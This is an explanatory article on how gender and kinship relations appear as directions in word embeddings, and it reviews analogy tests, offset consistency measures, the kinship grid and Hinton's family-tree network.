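# Gender and family relations as linear directions in word embeddings, and how training produces them

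## Word vectors and what it means for a direction to encode gender

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word in a computer program. Such a list is called a vector. A vector of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a vector of three marks a point in a room. Most embeddings have between 50 and 1,000 numbers, but the geometry works the same way, and the step from one word to another has a definite length and direction. In many of these spaces, the step from "man" to "woman" closely resembles the steps from "uncle" to "aunt" and from "king" to "queen". Researchers therefore say that one direction in the space encodes gender, meaning the distinction that English draws between such paired words. Nobody designs this direction. It appears when a program learns embeddings from ordinary text in which no one has marked any word as masculine or feminine.

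### How a program learns word vectors

Word vectors build on an idea from linguistics that words with similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, credit it to Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, who proposed it in the 1950s. The simplest way to represent a word's surroundings as numbers is to count how often every other word appears within a set distance of it, such as four words, in a long text. In the textbook's counts from Wikipedia, "computer" appears near "digital" 1,670 times and near "cherry" twice, while "pie" appears near "digital" 5 times and near "cherry" 442 times. Each word's counts form a vector, but an unwieldy one, with an entry for every word in the vocabulary and zeros in most of them.

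*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, a method developed at Google that produces short vectors instead. One version predicts a missing word from the words on either side of it, and the other, skip-gram, predicts a word's neighbours from the word itself. In the most common form of skip-gram, every word starts with a random vector. When the program reads "apricot jam", it shifts the vectors for "apricot" and "jam" slightly so that they match better, and shifts "apricot" away from a few random words, such as "Tolstoy". (Strictly, it keeps two vectors per word, one for when the word is at the centre and one for when it is a neighbour. Users often add the two or discard the neighbour vector.) Training needs no labels, because any word that appears next to "apricot" in the text counts as a correct answer. After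 training, people keep the vectors and discard the predictions.

GloVe (Global Vectors), developed at Stanford University in 2014, first counts how often words appear near each other across the whole text. It then searches for short vectors that reproduce the logarithms of those counts, adjusting for words like "the" that appear near most others. *Steering Word Embeddings*, an interactive article that uses GloVe vectors of 100 numbers, gives an intuition for how these vectors encode gender. "King" and "queen" share most of their contexts, such as thrones and crowns, and differ mainly in the same gendered contexts that distinguish "man" from "woman."

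Both methods give a word the same vector in every sentence. Large language models go on to compute a new vector for each occurrence of the word.

### Offsets and directions in two dimensions

Four geometric ideas are enough to state the gender claim exactly. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. It is large when both vectors have large values in the same places, but it also grows with the length of the vectors. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Using only counts of how often each word appears near "pie", "data" and "computer", Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 between "digital" and "information" and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information".

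An offset is the difference between the vectors of two paired words, such as aunt minus uncle. Its direction is where it points, regardless of its length.

Here is an invented space with two numbers per word:

| Masculine word | Feminine word | Offset | Cosine with the man-to-woman offset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| man (−1, 0) | woman (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| uncle (−1, 3) | aunt (1, 3) | (2, 0) | 1 |
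| king (−0.9, 5) | queen (0.6, 5.4) | (1.5, 0.4) | 0.97 |

The offsets for man/woman and uncle/aunt are identical. The royal offset is shorter and tilts upwards a little, which brings its cosine with the others down to 0.97. Suppose someone now tries to find "queen" by starting at "king" and adding the man-to-woman offset. That leads to (1.1, 5), which misses "queen" by 0.64, about a third of the length of the step. Yet "queen" is still the nearest word, since "king" and "aunt" each lie about 2 away. An analogy can therefore come out right while the offsets match only roughly. (Judged by angle from the origin instead of distance, "aunt" and "queen" practically tie, at 6.0 and 6.1 degrees from the target. Two dimensions leave words little room to differ.)

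The two-dimensional drawing is also misleading because parallel offsets are much weaker evidence of structure there than in a real embedding space. Two random arrows in two dimensions have a cosine of 0.97 or more about one time in twelve. In 100 dimensions, the cosine between random directions is typically around 0.1 in size, and 0.97 would almost never occur by chance. Plots of real embeddings, however, make the structure look clearer than it is. According to *Steering Word Embeddings*, its own plots look tidy partly because they show a few hand-picked words that vary along a common axis, and the pattern would be harder to see in a plot of the full vocabulary.

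Gender runs along the first number in the table only because the example was set up that way. Rotating the whole drawing by 45 degrees moves "man" to (−0.71, −0.71) and "woman" to (0.71, 0.71). The offset between them becomes (1.41, 1.41), with gender spread evenly over both numbers, while every distance and cosine stays the same. Word2vec and GloVe fit their vectors through dot products, which the rotation also leaves unchanged, so nothing in the text makes training line gender up with any one coordinate. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) make this explicit in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, where the best vectors for a given table of co-occurrences fit equally well on any set of perpendicular axes. Finding gender in an embedding therefore means estimating a direction, which will usually be a mixture of many coordinates.

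### From the parallelogram to word2vec

The geometry is forty years older than word2vec and began as a theory of how people reason by analogy. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed that concepts are points in a mental space, and that A is to B as C is to D when the step from A to B equals the step from C to D. The four points then form a parallelogram, and the ideal answer to "A is to B as C is to what?" lies at C + B − A. They illustrated this by placing eight kinship terms at the corners of a cube, with "son" at (0, 0, 0) and "aunt" at (1, 1, 1), and showing that "son is to daughter as uncle is to what?" leads exactly to "aunt".

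Rumelhart and Abrahamson had assigned those coordinates by hand, and called the kinship test merely intuitive. Their first experiment used data from an earlier study, which had asked people to rate how different 30 mammals were from each other and had fitted the ratings into three dimensions. They gave 35 students 30 problems, such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", with four possible answers each. About 71% of first choices went to the animal nearest the predicted point, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. This supported the model, but the evidence came from human judgements about animals, and nobody had yet shown that a space learned from text would have this shape.

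In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) of Microsoft Research showed that king minus man plus woman gives a vector very close to "queen". The paper illustrated the gender relation with three pairs of words. The vectors came from a recurrent neural network, a kind of model that reads a text word by word, trained on 320 million words of broadcast news to predict the next word. The network had no information about grammar or meaning. People often credit the result to word2vec, which was not used. KDnuggets' *The Amazing Power of Word Vectors* retells the finding with family words, as in "man is to woman as uncle is to aunt".

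It was less clear how far the pattern extended, because the three researchers' 8,000 analogy questions tested grammatical forms such as plurals and past tenses, and the gender pairs were only illustrations. The word2vec paper included a man-woman category in its own test, with pairs like brother/sister and grandson/granddaughter.

### Three claims that people run together

The method of the Microsoft paper rests on the assumption that one constant offset relates all pairs with the same relation. In practice "a direction encodes gender" may mean any of the following:

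1. Offsets of different pairs are parallel, so that woman minus man, aunt minus uncle and queen minus king point the same way.
2. Projection onto one direction tells masculine words from feminine ones. (Projecting a word means measuring how far along the direction it lies, which is its dot product with a vector of length 1 that points that way.)
3. Adding the direction changes a masculine word into its feminine partner or, inside a language model, changes a prediction of "king" into a prediction of "queen".

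All of these claims hold in the invented space, though the parallelism is only approximate for "king" and "queen". On the horizontal axis, "man", "uncle" and "king" are at −1, −1 and −0.9, and "woman", "aunt" and "queen" are at 1, 1 and 0.6, so a cut at zero separates the male words from the female words without error. But small changes to the table can make some of the claims false while others remain true.

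If we move "queen" up to (0.6, 9), its projection is still 0.6, and the cut at zero still sorts it correctly. But the offset from "king" to "queen" is now (1.5, 4), and its cosine with the man-to-woman offset is only 0.35. Adding the man-to-woman offset to "king" gives a point 4 units from "queen" and closer to "king" itself. Gender can still be read from the projection, even though this pair's offset is far from parallel to the man-to-woman offset and addition fails for the pair.

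If we put "queen" back and add "nephew" at (2, 1) and "niece" at (4, 1), the offset from "nephew" to "niece" is (2, 0), the same as from "man" to "woman". Projection still fails to separate the masculine words from the feminine ones, because "nephew" lies further to the feminine side than "woman" does. No other direction or cut-off works either, since "nephew" sits inside the triangle formed by "woman", "aunt" and "niece", and no straight line can separate it from all three. This can happen even when the offsets are parallel, because they determine only the difference within each pair, not where the pair lies.

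The lengths of the offsets matter as well. If "queen" were at (5, 5), the king-to-queen offset would have a cosine of exactly 1 with the others, but adding the man-to-woman offset to "king" would give a point 3.9 units short of "queen".

In a language model, a simple projection may recover gender from a vector even if the later stages of the model never use that information. In that case, shifting the vector along the gender direction need not change any prediction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists close counterparts of the three claims for large language models, calling them subspace, measurement and intervention claims.

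### Why the direction may hold more than gender

Even if all three claims held without exception, the direction could still encode more than gender. An offset reflects every difference in how the text uses two words. Averaging over many pairs tends to cancel differences peculiar to one pair, such as the upward tilt of the royal offset, but it keeps those the pairs share. Suppose that, in a collection of newspapers, feminine words appear nearer to words about nursing and housework than their masculine partners do. That difference recurs across pairs, so averaging can't separate it from gender. The offsets would still be parallel, projection would still sort the words correctly, and "king" would still lead to "queen".

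In the GloVe vectors used in *Steering Word Embeddings*, starting at "doctor" and adding the step from "man" to "woman" leads to "nurse", which is a different job, not the feminine form of "doctor". Jurafsky and Martin report that in word2vec vectors trained on news, the same step leads from "computer programmer" to "homemaker".

The analogy procedure probably explains part of this result. "Doctor" has no separate feminine form in English, analogy programs normally exclude the starting words from the possible answers, and "nurse" is a close neighbour of "doctor". But when the interactive article removes a set of gender directions from the vectors and repeats the analogy, the answer changes to "physician", so the gender directions also contributed to "nurse".

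Some formal definitions therefore add a separate condition that a direction encode only its own attribute. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a definition that includes "causal selectivity", which requires that a step along the direction for one attribute leave the probability of another unchanged. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) addresses the same problem in language models, where features that only correlate with a concept can be confused with it. Neither word2vec nor GloVe imposes such a condition in training. Both learn from which words appear near each other, and in the texts people write, gender seldom varies without other attributes varying too.

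## Testing whether the gender offset carries over from one pair to another

If a single offset represents gender, the offset from "man" to "woman" should also lead from "uncle" to "aunt", from "groom" to "bride", and between the words of other gendered pairs. For years researchers checked this mainly with the analogy test, which measures how often a program can find the fourth word of two matching pairs from the other three. The test is easy to run and gives a separate score for each kind of relation. But a program can pass when the offsets aren't parallel and fail when they are, so later work compares the offsets directly.

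### The analogy test step by step

Call the known pair a and b ("man" and "woman"), the new starting word c ("uncle") and the expected answer d ("aunt"). The program then does the following:

1. It adds the offset to the starting word, which gives the target c + b − a.
2. It computes the cosine between the target and every word in the vocabulary, often several hundred thousand of them.
3. It strikes a, b and c from the list.
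4. It returns the word with the highest cosine.

In one line, the answer is the word x, other than a, b and c, with the largest value of

cos(x, c + b − a).

An answer counts as correct only if it is exactly d. Mikolov and colleagues counted even synonyms as mistakes, so they thought a perfect score was unlikely.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that this procedure is equivalent to adding and subtracting ordinary word similarities. Scale all word vectors to length 1. The dot product of x with c + b − a is then the dot product with c, plus the one with b, minus the one with a, and each of these is a cosine. The length of the target is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The program therefore returns the word with the largest value of

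cos(x, c) + cos(x, b) − cos(x, a).

In the example, this is a word similar to "uncle" and "woman" but not to "man". Levy and Goldberg named the method 3CosAdd, after its three cosines.

The rewritten formula also shows that the method can fail when one large similarity outweighs the other two. For the word that relates to "Baghdad" as "England" relates to "London", the program returned "Mosul", another Iraqi city, instead of "Iraq". "Iraq" was slightly closer to "England" than "Mosul" was (0.153 against 0.130), but "Mosul" was much closer to "Baghdad" (0.755 against 0.631). Levy and Goldberg expected the same problem with "king", which they considered more royal than masculine. They proposed multiplying the first two cosines and dividing by the third, which gives small differences more weight. With their word2vec vectors, this raised accuracy on the Google test set from 62.7% to 66.7%.

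### Scores for gender on the Google set and BATS

Mikolov and colleagues published the Google set in the word2vec paper. It has 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar, divided into 14 categories, one of them for gender. In their early trials on the more frequent words, the overall score rose from 13% with 50 numbers per word and 24 million words of text to 50% with 600 numbers per word and 783 million words of text.

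Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, counts 506 questions in the gender category, which many papers call "family". Combining each of 23 pairs with each of the other 22 gives this number. The questions are far from independent, since a single badly placed pair appears in 44 of them, 22 times as the source of the offset and 22 times as the pair to complete.

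Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec vectors on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and got 76.5% of the family questions right with their multiplying method. The same vectors scored 90.5% on well-known capitals and 14.6% on currencies, so gender was among the better categories but not the best. Long, uncompressed vectors, with one association score for each possible neighbouring word, got 60.1% of the family questions right. About a quarter of their roughly 200 wrong answers were "daughter", which had the right gender but was the wrong relative. Levy and Goldberg describe the word as a sort of prototypical female.

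An ordinary analogy question takes its offset from one pair, and a different pair may give a different answer. Ethayarajh (2019), in *Rotate King to get Queen*, instead averaged the offsets of all the pairs in a category and applied that average to every starting word. With GloVe vectors, the family category scored 91.3%, or 21 of 23 pairs. The cosine between the predicted point and the correct word averaged 0.859, the highest of the 14 categories. This is closer to a test of a single gender direction, although each pair contributed to the average it was tested with. A high cosine with "aunt" is also easier to reach if "uncle" was already close to "aunt".

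Ethayarajh got the same 91.3% when he replaced the addition with a rotation of the whole space or with a more general linear map, so the score doesn't prove that gender is only a fixed offset. But the agreement is less surprising because he had fitted both maps to imitate adding that offset to randomly chosen words.

*Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a larger and more varied test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations with 50 pairs each, makes 99,200 questions from them, and accepts several answers where more than one is reasonable. The relations fall into four equal groups: inflections such as student/students, derived words such as life/lifeless, dictionary relations such as synonyms and opposites, and "encyclopedic" relations such as capitals. The male–female relation,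 with pairs like actor/actress, is in the encyclopedic group.

Gladkova and colleagues trained GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS. Lee and colleagues describe the same drop as from a reported 75% to under 30%. Much of the drop probably comes from the choice of questions. Capitals alone make up 57% of the Google questions about meaning, while BATS has many relations that hardly any embedding handles, such as animals and their shelters. An overall score on either set is therefore a poor guide to how well an embedding handles gender.

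However, the male–female category also did badly on BATS. Gladkova and colleagues tested it with vectors made by compressing a table of co-occurrence statistics, and its accuracy was between 20% and 25%, depending on how many neighbouring words they counted. The gap between this result and the 76.5% for family words doesn't show that gender offsets work only within the family, because the vectors and the scoring formula differ as well as the pairs. A comparable set of compressed vectors scored only 49.9% on the Google questions, against GloVe's 80.4%. Family pairs may still have an advantage over titles such as "king" and "queen", but explaining why would require a closer look at kinship.

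These scores describe embeddings from 2013 to 2019, not current language models. Researchers still use the Google set in theoretical work, as Korchinski and colleagues do with Wikipedia embeddings.

### Why a correct answer may owe little to the offset

The test depends almost entirely on the rule in step 3, which excludes answers such as "uncle" to the question "man is to woman as uncle is to what?" When Linzen dropped the rule, the top word was the starting word c in 93% of cases and b in another 5%, leaving about 2% for all other words, including the right answer.

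Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found a similar drop in word2vec's accuracy on the inflections in BATS, from 68.6% to 9.9%. They reject the explanation, which they trace to Rogers and colleagues (2017) and Schluter (2018), that offsets are too short to leave the neighbourhood of the starting word. The offsets in a relation have similar lengths, so if the offset from "uncle" to "aunt" is long enough to reach "aunt", the offset from "man" to "woman" should also be long enough to get from "uncle" to "aunt".

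Adding one pair's offset to a word from another pair tends to give a point closer to that word than to its partner, because the offsets are not parallel enough. For vectors of length 1, adding the man-to-woman offset to "uncle" gives a point closer to "aunt" than to "uncle" only if it covers more than half of the distance towards "aunt". If both offsets are equally long, their cosine must therefore be above 0.5. In the word2vec vectors that Fournier and colleagues examined, the average cosine between offsets was about 0.3 even for inflections, the group with the most parallel offsets. For pairs of random words, the average was zero. The offsets in a relation can therefore be much more parallel than chance would produce, while the starting word still ranks above the correct answer unless the rule excludes it.

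The rule is especially harmful when people use analogies to look for bias, as in going from "doctor" to "nurse". Fournier and colleagues cite Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), who argued that the test is unsuitable for detecting bias.

With the input words excluded, the program can often answer correctly by picking the nearest remaining word. "Queen" is close to "king" in most embeddings, so almost any small step from "king" might give "queen" as the answer. Linzen measured this effect by running the test without the offset. In vectors he trained with five neighbouring words on each side, the standard method averaged 60% across the categories. Returning the nearest neighbour of c scored about 24%, and ignoring a and looking for a word close to both b and c scored about 31%.

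Plurals were the worst case, where choosing the nearest neighbour alone scored 70%. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it should lead away from the plural, but even that scored 45%. A high score for plurals may therefore show little more than that "bananas" lies near "banana".

Linzen also reversed the questions, going from "woman" to "man" and from "aunt" to "uncle". If offsets are consistent, the reversed questions should be as easy as the originals, because only the sign of the offset changes. Accuracy instead fell by 11 percentage points on average, and from 90% to 53% for common capitals. It tended to fall most in the categories where the nearest-neighbour baseline also fell most, with a correlation of 0.72. Accuracy evidently depends on how many words are close to the starting word, as well as on the offset.

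The offset still helped in Linzen's experiments. The standard method beat the baselines in every category, including gender, and a program that only looked up neighbours reached less than half its accuracy on average. The vectors with the lowest overall score, which he had trained with a context of two words on each side, gained the most from the offset. They scored 53% with the standard method, but only 11% with the nearest neighbour alone. Ranking embeddings by their analogy scores could therefore favour the ones whose offsets contribute less.

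Fournier and colleagues give the algebra behind the near-neighbour problem. Write o for the known offset (woman minus man) and o′ for the one under test (aunt minus uncle). Apart from a scaling factor, the score of the correct answer is

c · d + o · o′ + o · c.

The first term measures how similar "uncle" and "aunt" already are. Only the second compares the two offsets, and the third does not depend on which answer is correct. Across the 40 relations of BATS, the first term was large, and the second was positive but nearly always smaller. Rogers and colleagues had already found that accuracy is higher when the words within a pair are more similar. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review of the field, also reports that the method performs worse when the words in a question are less alike.

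Levy and Goldberg tested a method that ignores similarity and chooses the word whose offset from "king" points most nearly the same way as the offset from "man" to "woman". Accuracy on the Google set dropped from 62.7% to 14.5%. They explain that this search is likely to find a feminine word but not necessarily a royal one. Matching directions did better than 3CosAdd, with 44.8% against 38.5%, on a different task that ranks a few dozen given pairs by how well they fit a relation. The direction of an offset therefore carries information about the relation, but picking one word out of an entire vocabulary also requires closeness to the starting word.

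### Comparing offsets with those of shuffled pairs

Another test skips the search and computes the cosines between the offsets, but it is hard to know how large a cosine should count as evidence. Rogers and colleagues compared one correct analogy with one false one and found the offsets about equally similar in both.

Fournier and colleagues, building on Schluter's work, point out that parallel offsets can also arise without any relation between the partners. If an embedding puts all countries in one region and all capitals in another, far away, the offset from France to Paris points in much the same direction as the one from China to Beijing, but so do the offsets from France to Beijing and from China to Paris.

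The invented two-dimensional space of the previous section shows how this would work for gender. The uncle-to-aunt and king-to-queen offsets there have a cosine of 0.97. If we swap the partners, the offsets from "uncle" to "queen" and from "king" to "aunt" have a cosine of −0.22, so the correct pairing stands out. If we then move "aunt" and "queen" 20 units to the right, the cosine rises to nearly 1 for the correct pairs, but it also rises to 0.98 for the swapped pairs. Someone who checked only the correct pairs would think the result had improved, even though it now hardly depends on which words are paired.

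Fournier and colleagues therefore report two scores. The offset concentration score is the average cosine between the offsets of a relation. The pairing consistency score is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the correct pairs is larger than one from shuffled pairs, in which each starting word gets another word's partner. They average this probability over 50 shuffles. A score of 1 means that the correct pairs always have more parallel offsets, and 0.5 means that the pairing makes no difference.

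These are the results for word2vec vectors trained on Google News, with averages over the relations in each group of BATS:

| Group | Average cosine, correct pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflections (student/students) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derived words (life/lifeless) | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic (Athens/Greece, actor/actress) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
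| Dictionary relations (clean/dirty) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

All four groups score above 0.5, so the embedding encodes something about which words belong together. The effect is strong for inflections but weak for the encyclopedic group, which includes male–female pairs. Most of that group's parallelism survives shuffling, and when Fournier and colleagues replaced its starting words with random words, the average cosine rose slightly, to 0.204. The encyclopedic group's offsets are more parallel than those of derived words, but less of that parallelism comes from the correct pairing.

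Other embeddings gave similar patterns. The encyclopedic group scored 0.623 in GloVe and 0.674 in ConceptNet Numberbatch, which also uses a hand-built database of general knowledge. It scored 0.513, barely above chance, in the input vectors of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) concludes from these results that word vectors encode regularities as directions, beyond mere similarity, but that 3CosAdd is not a useful way to measure them.

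Fournier and colleagues published only group averages, so the evidence for gender itself is limited. The encyclopedic group, which includes gender, has nine other relations, such as animals and their sounds, and things and their colours. In the compressed vectors of Gladkova and colleagues, male–female pairs had the third-highest analogy accuracy of the ten relations, at 25%, behind capitals and national languages. Animal young, sounds and shelters scored 3% or less. Gender's pairing consistency is therefore probably above the group's average too, though analogy accuracy is an unreliable guide to it.

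A middling score would also mean something different for gender than for capitals. Shuffled gender pairs still run from a masculine word to a feminine one, so a strong gender direction makes their offsets more parallel too. In the stretched example above, the swapped pairs are almost parallel because gender separates the words so well. An embedding could therefore score close to 0.5 on pairing consistency and still have a direction that sorts masculine words from feminine ones. But "uncle" and "aunt" wouldn't match closely apart from gender, so adding the offset to "uncle" couldn't single out "aunt" from the other feminine words.

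## Family terms as evidence: gender, generation and line of descent

Many English kin terms come in pairs that differ mainly in gender. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026), a study of how language models reason about families, uses puzzles that break kin terms into their parts. In one, Ben is Eric's parent, Julia is Ben's sibling, and Julia is female, so she is Eric's aunt. Changing only Julia's gender would change the answer to "uncle".

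### The kinship grid

Common English family terms depend on generation and line of descent as well as gender. The direct line consists of a person's ancestors and descendants. Collateral relatives, such as a parent's siblings and their children, share an ancestor with the person but are neither ancestors nor descendants.

| Generation | Direct line | Collateral line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two up | grandfather / grandmother | great-uncle / great-aunt |
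| One up | father / mother | uncle / aunt |
| Same | (the person) | brother / sister, cousin |
| One down | son / daughter | nephew / niece |
| Two down | grandson / granddaughter | great-nephew / great-niece |

"Cousin" has no masculine and feminine forms, so it leaves a gap in the grid and provides no offset to measure. "Husband" and "wife" fall outside the grid because they describe a relation by marriage, not descent. The grid is also specific to English. Mandarin, for example, has different words for a father's elder and younger brothers. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025), in which neural networks develop their own kinship vocabularies, uses a family graph with separate places for relatives such as a mother's elder brother.

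The eight terms from "father" to "niece" in the rows one up and one down, leaving out siblings and cousins, fit on the corners of a cube, which is how Rumelhart and Abrahamson drew them by hand. If gender, generation and line of descent each add a fixed offset, then

aunt = son + gender + generation + line.

The vector for "son" and the three offsets determine the vectors for all eight words, whereas eight unrelated words would need eight separate vectors. The grid can therefore be tested by using four suitable words to fix the offsets, then comparing the predicted vectors for the other four with the measured ones. Korchinski and colleagues derive additive structure of this kind from a model of word attributes.

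The grid also ties the gender offsets to the generation offsets. If the gender offset is the same for both generations of collateral relatives, then

aunt − uncle = niece − nephew.

Moving two terms across gives

aunt − niece = uncle − nephew,

which means that the generation offset is the same for women and men. The two statements are one fact written in two ways. When they fail, the amount by which they fail (aunt − uncle − niece + nephew) is an interaction term, a part of the vectors that depends on gender and generation together. A single pair of words could never reveal it.

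Family terms all belong to one subject, so a direction estimated only from them may also pick up family roles such as childcare. Some also have other uses. A "father" may be a priest, a "sister" may be a nun, and "Uncle Sam" is a name for the United States. Still, the same offset has to work for parents, children, aunts and uncles, and grandparents, who differ considerably in age and way of life.

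### Uncle and aunt compared with king and queen

"Queen" is a less exact partner for "king" than "aunt" is for "uncle". A queen may be a bee, a chess piece, a playing card or a drag performer, and Queen is a rock band. "King" is a common surname. Even as royal titles, the words aren't symmetrical, because a king's wife is normally a queen while a reigning queen's husband is usually a prince. Word2vec and GloVe give each word a single vector, which reflects all of its uses.

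*Analogies Explained* (2019) shows where such uses enter the arithmetic by splitting the difference between "queen" and king − man + woman into several error terms. One term, the paraphrase error, is small if "man" and "queen" together tend to have the same words around them as "king" and "woman" together. Words about bees and guitar solos raise this error because they are likely to appear near "queen" but not near "king" or "woman". The other terms come from statistical dependence between the words within each pair. In the embedding that the paper examines, the total error was smaller for "queen" than for the other words plotted, so "queen" was still the best answer, though not an exact one.

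Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, suggested informally in a 2024 video on transformers (the networks behind current language models) that family terms illustrate the gender direction better than "king" and "queen" do. There are good reasons to expect him to be right, and the family category's high scores in Ethayarajh's results fit his suggestion. But that category also contains "king" and "queen", so its average can't show how they compare with "uncle" and "aunt". A direct check would compare the direction and length of each pair's offset with the average offset of the other pairs.

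### Which family relations can be a fixed offset

The step from "uncle" to "aunt" relates two words, whereas "aunt of", "sibling of", "child of" and "mother of" relate particular people. A program that represents each person by a vector can't represent most of these relations between people by a fixed offset.

Take Colin and Charlotte, a brother and sister from a family tree that Geoffrey Hinton used in 1986. Let r be the offset for "sibling". Since each is the other's sibling, an exact offset would require

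Colin + r = Charlotte and Charlotte + r = Colin.

Adding the two equations and cancelling the names leaves 2r = 0, so r is zero and Colin and Charlotte have the same vector. The same proof applies to spouses and to any other symmetric relation (one that holds in both directions).

Allowing some error doesn't help. Suppose Colin + r only has to be nearer to Charlotte than to Colin, and Charlotte + r only has to be nearer to Colin than to Charlotte. The first condition requires r to move Colin more than halfway along the line towards Charlotte, and the second requires it to move Charlotte more than halfway in the opposite direction, so no single r can meet both. An analogy test could easily hide this problem, because if it excludes the starting person as an answer, even an offset of zero might lead to the sibling.

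The proof does not apply to the gender offset between words, because that offset has a direction. Adding it leads from "uncle" to "aunt", and subtracting it leads back. But the relation "counterpart of the other gender" is symmetric. It leads from "uncle" to "aunt" and from "aunt" to "uncle", so no fixed offset can represent it.

Relations with several answers cause a similar collapse. Colin and Charlotte are both children of Victoria, so an exact offset for "child" would have to lead from Victoria to both of them, which is possible only if their vectors are identical. An exact offset m for "mother" has the same problem, even though each person has only one mother. If Colin + m = Victoria and Charlotte + m = Victoria, then Colin and Charlotte must have the same vector.

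The order in which offsets are added also makes no difference to the result. If f is the offset for "father" and m the offset for "mother", then for a person at x, the father's mother is at x + f + m and the mother's father is at x + m + f. These are the same point, although one grandparent is a woman and the other is a man.

### Rotations and general linear maps

Adding a fixed offset is one simple way to turn one vector into another. Another is to multiply by a matrix, a table of numbers used as weights, so that each number in the new vector is a weighted sum of the old ones. Rotations and reflections are matrices that keep all lengths and angles the same, and a reflection flips the space as a mirror would. Applying a reflection or a 180-degree rotation twice returns every point to where it started, so either can swap two spouses without giving them the same vector.

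Rotations and reflections never merge two different points, however, so they can't map both Colin and Charlotte to the same mother. A general matrix can do this by flattening the direction in which brother and sister differ. Matrix multiplication also usually depends on order, so a father's mother and a mother's father can be different people.

| Relation | Fixed offset | Rotation or reflection | General matrix |
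| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masculine word to feminine word | possible | possible | possible |
| Spouse | only if spouses coincide | possible | possible |
| Mother of several children | only if the children coincide | only if the children coincide | possible |
| Child, where there are several | only if the children coincide | only if the children coincide | only if the children coincide |

The last row is the same throughout because any exact map gives only one result for each starting point. At best, a program can aim for a point close to all the correct answers.

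Ethayarajh fitted rotations (possibly combined with a reflection) and general matrices to reproduce the offset for gendered words. He fitted them on 2,000 random words because there are far fewer gendered pairs than numbers in a vector, so fitting to those pairs would have risked overfitting. Both kinds of map matched the offset's accuracy on gendered words, and their average cosine with the correct word was 0.840, slightly below the offset's. Across all 14 categories, the general matrices were the most accurate at 79.8%, followed by offsets at 78.2% and rotations at 76.1%.

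A rotation can move masculine words to the same places as an offset does, even though a rotation leaves the origin fixed and an offset moves every point. Suppose every word has a first number of 10, and a second number of −1 if it is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. Turning the space by 11.4 degrees in the plane of these two numbers moves (10, −1) to (10, 1), whatever the word's other numbers are. This takes "man" to "woman" and "uncle" to "aunt", exactly as adding 2 to the second number would. The two maps give different results for these words only when applied a second time, and neither then leads back to the masculine word. Ethayarajh's results therefore don't show whether gender in embeddings behaves more like a rotation than like an offset.

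*Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (Freenor and Alvarez, 2025) applies rotations to whole sentences. It argues that current embedding models place sentences on the surface of a sphere, so moving in a straight line leaves the surface. For each pair of sentences, such as a statement and its negation, the method rotates the sphere until the first sentence reaches a fixed reference point, then records the distance and direction from there to the second. It averages these displacements over many pairs. To negate a new sentence, it carries the average displacement back to that sentence's position and follows it along the surface.

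Freenor and Alvarez tested negation, conditional sentences and politeness in seven languages with three embedding models. Negation scored highest, with an average cosine of 0.788 between the predicted and actual vectors. As with pairs of words, this figure partly reflects how close a sentence and its negation already are. They also report that the changes give consistent results in any order. That suits negation and politeness, but it would be a fault in a representation of "father of" and "mother of", where order matters. The work shows that rotations are useful for some properties of sentences, but it did not test gender.

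### Hinton's family-tree network

Long before word2vec, *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) trained a neural network on family relations to see which features of people it would develop. The data described 24 people from two families, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same shape. In the English tree, Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine have James and Jennifer. Victoria and James are the parents of Colin and Charlotte. Arthur married Margaret, and Jennifer married Charles.

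Each fact had the form "person 1, relation, person 2", as in "Colin, aunt, Jennifer". The twelve relations were father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. Hinton counted 104 facts, while later papers such as *Neural Structural Reasoner* (2026) give 112 for the same data. Both figures are right, because the trees allow 104 questions, such as "Who is Colin's aunt?", and these have 112 answers. Colin, Charlotte and their Italian counterparts each have two uncles and two aunts.

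The network was small enough for Hinton to look at every connection:

1. The input layer had one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relations. For "Colin" and "aunt", one unit in each group was active, so nothing in the input made Colin more similar to Charlotte than to an Italian grandparent.
2. Six units received the information about the person, and another six received the relation.
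3. Both groups fed into a central layer of 12 units.
4. The central layer fed into six further units.
5. The output layer had 24 units, one for each possible answer.

The six numbers for person 1 are an early example of an embedding. Hinton trained the network by gradient descent. He used back-propagation, which works backwards from the output errors to find how each connection should change. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made both the method and this network widely known.

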